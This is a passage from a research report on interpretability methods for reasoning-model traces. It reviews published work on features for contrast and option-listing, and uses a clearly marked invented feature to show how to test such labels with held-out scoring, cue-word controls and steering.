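For the wording pair, researchers should measure the feature's strength at "24", after the edit. They should also sample again after the edited sentence, because Cheng and colleagues' replacements show that a hedge can make the model less certain. The two claims in a pair should match in difficulty and position in the trace. Hedged right answers will be the scarcest, at about 62 per 1,000 answers by the rates above, but they are needed to show that a feature for doubtful wording is not a feature for errors.

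## Contrast and alternative enumeration: one label put through every test

Studies of reasoning traces mostly treat "but" and "however" as signs of backtracking or doubt, so they provide little evidence about contrast itself. In the closest work, linguists have annotated large collections of text with discourse relations (links between statements), such as cause, example and contrast.

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from 2019, that handle 13 of these relations. They gave the model the start of a short text, a linking word and two possible endings. After "Bob is hungry so", the right ending is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry but", it is "the canteen is closed". For every connection between the model's components, they used attribution patching to estimate how far copying activations from the "so"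 run into the "but" run would move the model towards "he goes to the canteen". They called the connections with the largest effects a circuit.

For most relations, a circuit with about 0.2% of the model's connections restored around 90% of its preference for the original ending. A circuit for an unrelated skill, working out which of two people a sentence refers to, levelled off at about 50%. Connections found only in the discourse circuits appeared only from the middle of the network onwards, which suggests that the model turns the linking word into something more abstract.

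This doesn't show that the model represents contrast separately from the words that signal it. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the linking word, so a circuit that carried only the identity of that word would restore the answer as well as one that represented opposition. The circuits for any two relations also shared 80 to 120 of their 200 strongest connections, so much of each circuit probably handles the task in general. Miao and Kan had also trained the model on the task beforehand. A test of contrast itself would need pairs with no linking word, such as "24 is a common multiple of 4 and 6. The smallest is 12."

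The closest published feature in reasoning models is a category that Venhoff and colleagues found in Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B and named "Evaluating Options". In these sentences, the model accepts or rejects a candidate answer, often starting with "However" or "But". The name refers to judging, which can be worded without a contrast.

### Conflict between perspectives

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) study something close to contrast. They argue that reasoning models work by simulating a discussion among several voices. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count four conversational behaviours in each trace for 8,262 problems, including conflict of perspectives. Their definition of conflict covers disagreement, correction or tension with another perspective, and its examples include "Wait, that can't be right" and "No, actually". Many such sentences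 would count as backtracking under this report's working definitions.

Gemini's counts of conflicts agreed well with a person's (intraclass correlation 0.864). The share of traces with more than one conflict was about 29 percentage points higher for QwQ-32B than for the ordinary chat model built on the same base, after controlling for the problem and the length of the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the researchers report significant increases in the other three behaviours but not in conflict.

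They then looked for a feature to steer, using a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, trained on general text. For each feature, a smaller Gemini model judged how many of about 50 passages were conversations. They picked feature 30939 from those that fired mostly in conversations and near the start of sentences. It fires on words such as "Oh!", and Gemini described it as a discourse marker for surprise, realization or acknowledgment. About 66% of its sampled firings were in conversations, and it is active on about one token in 6,000.

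The test was Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Each setting covered 1,024 problems.

| Strength of steering | Accuracy | Change in conflicts per trace |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 23.8% | −1.3 |
| 0 | 27.1% | |
| +10 | 54.8% | +1.1 |

The rise in accuracy is large, and steering an arbitrary feature would probably not have matched it. As a control, the researchers also steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, on 16 problems each. Both groups raised accuracy much less than feature 30939 did, and the conversational features did about four points better than the non-conversational ones.

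Conflict does not seem to explain the gain. Removing 1.3 conflicts per trace lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, while adding 1.1 came with a gain of 27.7 points. In the researchers' statistical model, about three quarters of the gain is a direct effect of steering. The rest comes through checking results, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Trying many combinations also helps in Countdown, so any feature that keeps the model trying could raise accuracy.

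Gemini's description is a reasonable name for what feature 30939 responds to in general text. The steering result supports the claim that amplifying the feature makes this model check more, revise more and solve more Countdown problems, but it doesn't support the name "conflict of perspectives". The judge would count more conflicts even if steering only made phrases such as "Wait" and "No, actually" more common, and Kim and colleagues didn't test the effect of making those phrases more likely by other means.

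### Published labels close to "alternative enumeration"

None of these studies uses the label "alternative enumeration", but some use similar ones. Galichin and colleagues group two features, 22708 and 62446, under "Exploration of Multiple Methods". GPT-4o named the group from text written under steering, and the researchers reviewed the groups by hand. Amplifying the features made the model compare several strategies, and suppressing them made it commit to the first workable one. But the researchers don't report how many methods the model considered, and they selected both features with a word list that includes "alternatively" and "another".

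Venhoff and colleagues' sentence-level categories include four more.

| Label | Model | Strongest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting Possibilities | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "Maybe it's B or something else." |
| Listing Additional Considerations | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | "I also think about the situation itself." |
| Generating Candidate Answers | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | A plan to imagine what a multiple-choice question might look like |
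| Speculating answer choices | QwQ-32B | A guess that the question comes from a test whose options are missing |

None of these passages clearly offers two or more options, as the working definition of alternative enumeration requires. According to its description, the QwQ category covers sentences that invent answer choices when the question's own list is missing or unclear. But when a base model was steered with these categories, this one accounted for 17% of the interventions on school mathematics problems, which ask for a number and have no answer choices. The category must capture something broader than its name suggests, or something different.

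To check the labels, Venhoff and colleagues had a language model sort sentences into categories by title and description, and rate how well each sentence fitted. People agreed with these judgments only moderately, with kappa or correlation values of 0.45 to 0.52. For one model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a person also labelled all 15 categories without seeing the automatic labels. Eight labels matched exactly, six matched partly and one did not match. The person tended to name the subject, as in "Calculate physical properties", where the language model had named the function, "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers prefer the functional names, but both labels fit the same passages. Checking whether the category also includes formulas from outside physics would show which label is right.

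Neither study tested its label on sentences with the behaviour but not the cue words, or on sentences with the cue words but not the behaviour. The rest of this section uses an invented feature to show what a full test would involve.

### The first label and its rivals

The invented feature's ten strongest passages come from mathematics traces, and each contains "Alternatively" or "or maybe". Three of them are:

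> Factoring the quadratic isn't leading anywhere. Alternatively, I could complete the square.
>
> The pattern could repeat every six terms, but I can't see why it would. Or maybe it depends on whether the term is even.
>
> Listing every case will take pages. Alternatively, count the cases that fail and subtract.

A labelling model gives the label "alternative enumeration" because every passage contains two ideas. The working definition already casts doubt on this label, since it requires two or more options that the reasoning model has yet to choose between or work through. In all three passages, the reasoning model has more or less abandoned the first idea.

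At least four other labels fit. The feature could respond to the words themselves, to hedging, to backtracking, or to a narrower event, in which the trace moves from an unfinished approach to a new one. This last event is a kind of backtracking because the trace abandons a plan, but backtracking also includes correcting a wrong number.

### Eight test sentences

Each test sentence follows earlier text, because the labels differ in what they require of that text. All the examples come from a trace that counts the two-digit numbers divisible by both 4 and 6. The activation strengths are invented. Each is an average over the tokens after any cue word, and a value above 2 counts as firing.

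| Earlier text | Test sentence | Labels that predict firing | Invented strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Listing, a formula and the least common multiple would all work here." | Alternative enumeration | 0.4 |
| None | "I could list them all. Alternatively, I could use a formula." | Alternative enumeration; the words | 1.2 |
| "12, 24, 36. Listing them all takes too long." | "Alternatively, divide 99 by 12 and round down." | The words; backtracking; new approach after an unfinished one | 6.9 |
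| "12, 24, 36. Listing them all takes too long." | "Dividing 99 by 12 and rounding down is quicker." | Backtracking; new approach after an unfinished one | 5.6 |
| "The list has eight numbers, so the answer is eight." | "Alternatively, 99 divided by 12 is 8.25, which rounds down to eight." | The words | 1.1 |
| "The least common multiple is 24." | "No, 12 is divisible by both, so it is 12." | Backtracking | 0.7 |
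| "The list has eight numbers." | "So maybe the answer is eight." | Hedging | 0.3 |
| "The list is getting longer." | "It now contains 12, 24, 36 and 48." | None | 0.1 |

The feature barely activates on the list of three methods with no cue word, which is the clearest case of alternative enumeration. It does activate on "Alternatively, divide 99 by 12 and round down", which leaves only one option open. It doesn't activate on the plain list of numbers, which are not options. We would expect this under every label, so the number list only tests whether the feature responds to lists in general.

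Only the label "opens a new approach after an unfinished one" agrees with all eight results. The label needs the word "unfinished" because the feature stays low on the sentence that checks the finished count of eight, even though that sentence also introduces a second method.

Eight sentences are enough to suggest a label, but confirming it would take dozens of each kind, from many problems. The narrower label also came from looking at these results, so the next test has to use new text.

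### Scoring the labels on new text

Suppose annotators mark 10,000 sentences for every candidate behaviour, without seeing the activations. The sentences come from traces of problems that were not used to find or label the feature. The feature fires on 150 of them. The table compares three labels, treating the feature as a detector of the behaviour each one names. The last column gives the detection score, assuming the scorer applies the label perfectly.

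| Label | Sentences that fit the label | Of these, the feature fires on | Precision | Recall | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The words "Alternatively" and "or maybe" | 140 | 90 | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| Alternative enumeration | 200 | 30 | 20% | 15% | 59% |
| New approach after an unfinished one | 160 | 120 | 80% | 75% | 90% |

The word label gets a respectable 80% on detection, so a researcher who tried only that label might have stopped there.

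The 80% precision of the best label is an average over strong and weak firings. Suppose the 150 firings divide as follows:

| Strength | Firings | Fit "new approach after an unfinished one" |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6 | 50 | 49 |
| 4 to 6 | 50 | 44 |
| 2 to 4 | 50 | 27 |

Above a strength of 4, precision is 93% (93/100), but recall falls to 58% (93/160). Below 4, almost half the firings don't fit the label. The label should therefore state the threshold.

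### Crossing the words with the behaviour

The scores don't show how much of the firing comes from the cue words, because new approaches often begin with "Alternatively". Researchers collect 50 sentences for each combination of cue words and behaviour in the two-by-two comparison, matched for position in the trace. They repeat the comparison for alternative enumeration, using only places where the trace has no unfinished approach. The averages are invented.

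| Behaviour tested | Behaviour and cue | Behaviour only | Cue only | Neither | Effect of words | Effect of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New approach after an unfinished one | 6.8 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Alternative enumeration | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.15 | 0.15 |

Opening a new approach has more than three times the effect of the words. Enumeration has an effect of 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.28 if strengths vary as much as in the earlier example. The effect of enumeration could therefore easily be zero, which rules out the first label.

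The feature still responds a little to the words. The published label can mention this or give the four averages so readers can judge.

### Steering the feature

So far the label describes where the feature fires. To see what the feature does, researchers steer with its direction, ablate it, and have a judge count what changes without giving the judge a list of cue words. The invented results below are averages over 100 traces per condition.

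| Condition | Cue words per trace | New approaches after unfinished ones | Lists of options | Coherent traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 98% |
| Random direction of equal size | 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 96% |
| Cue words made more likely | 9 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 95% |
| Feature amplified | 9 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 94% |
| Feature amplified, cue words banned | 0 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 92% |
| Feature ablated | 2 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 98% |

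Amplifying the feature more than doubles the number of new approaches. Making the words equally common by other means adds far fewer new approaches, and most of the increase from amplification remains when the model can't write the words. The number of option lists hardly changes in any condition, so the feature doesn't promote alternative enumeration either.

Ablation has a smaller effect, a drop from 2.0 to 1.6. If the counts vary from trace to trace with a standard deviation of 1.5, the difference has a standard error of about 0.2, so the effect is probably real but modest. Other features presumably also help the model switch approach, so "the feature responsible for changing approach" would be too strong a name.

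Researchers should also report text length and the number of cue words per thousand tokens. When Cheng, Lu and colleagues suppressed feature 28634, the model wrote longer, more repetitive text with more cue words, so a rise in cue words alone is weak evidence of extra reflection. Accuracy belongs in a separate column, since it doesn't test the label.

### What a published label should state

Current reports usually give much less than this. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (2026) is typical of work on reasoning traces. It uses GPT-4o to name each feature from the ten passages that activate it most and ten random passages that don't. It then reports how often each labelled concept appears and how much accuracy differs when it is present. These numbers are useful, but they don't show whether the label is right. The features also come from a separate text-embedding model that reads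 the traces, so they describe the text rather than the activations of the model that wrote it.

Ma and colleagues offer a good example of how to report failures. For every feature tested in one configuration, they print three passages that strongly activate it, an interpretation, a verdict, passages without reasoning that activate it, and paraphrases of reasoning that don't. Feature 13118 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct responds to words such as "separately" and "individually" in step-by-step text. Two of the printed examples are more informative than its label. The feature activates on instructions for packing china, which contain no reasoning, but not on a reworded calculation of the time between half past ten and noon.

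A complete entry would have seven parts. The right-hand column fills them in for the invented feature.

| Part | What to state | Entry for the invented feature |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Model, layer, and the texts used to train the dictionary, write the label and test it | Labelled on mathematics traces; tested on 10,000 sentences from other problems |
| Range of strengths | Threshold for firing, and how the fit changes with strength | Label holds above 4; only 54% of firings between 2 and 4 fit |
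| Precision | Share of firings that fit, on unselected text, with the base rate | 93% above 4; 1.6% of sentences show the behaviour |
| Recall | Share of the behaviour that the feature catches | 58% above 4 |
| Cue-controlled result | Averages for all four groups | 6.8 with behaviour and cue, 5.2 behaviour only, 1.4 cue only, 0.2 neither |
| Causal result | Effect of amplifying and ablating, with controls | New approaches rise from 2.0 to 4.4 per trace, against 2.6 when only the words become more likely; ablation lowers them to 1.6 |
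| Known failures | Passages that wrongly activate the feature or fail to | Fires on "The bridge is closed, so take the ferry"; misses most changes of algorithm in programming traces |

The entry should also say how well the annotators agreed, since precision and recall can't be more reliable than the labels used to calculate them. Scores for single features are unstable, so the test needs to be repeated at least once on a fresh sample.

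Few features will pass every test, and many studies will lack the resources to run them all. A label can still be accurate if it is limited to what the evidence supports.

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Top activations only | "Strongest on 'Alternatively' and 'or maybe' in mathematics traces" |
| Good scores on new text, no cue control | "Usually active where a trace opens a new approach after an unfinished one; may depend on cue words" |
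| Good scores and cue control, no steering | "Tracks new approaches after unfinished ones, with or without cue words; effect on the model unknown" |
| Cue control failed | "The words 'Alternatively' and 'or maybe' at the start of a sentence" |
| Steering only | "Makes this model open more new approaches when amplified" |
| All tests passed | "Opens a new approach after an unfinished one, above strength 4, in mathematics traces" |

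The same rules would change some published names. "Exploration of Multiple Methods" would become "according to GPT-4o, the model compares more strategies when this feature is amplified". Kim and colleagues' feature 30939 would need two statements, "fires on 'Oh!' and similar words, mostly in conversation" and "raises accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8% when added at strength 10". "Suggesting Possibilities" would become "strongest on sentences with 'maybe', 'perhaps' or 'alternatively'", until someone tests the feature on a list of options that contains none of those words.
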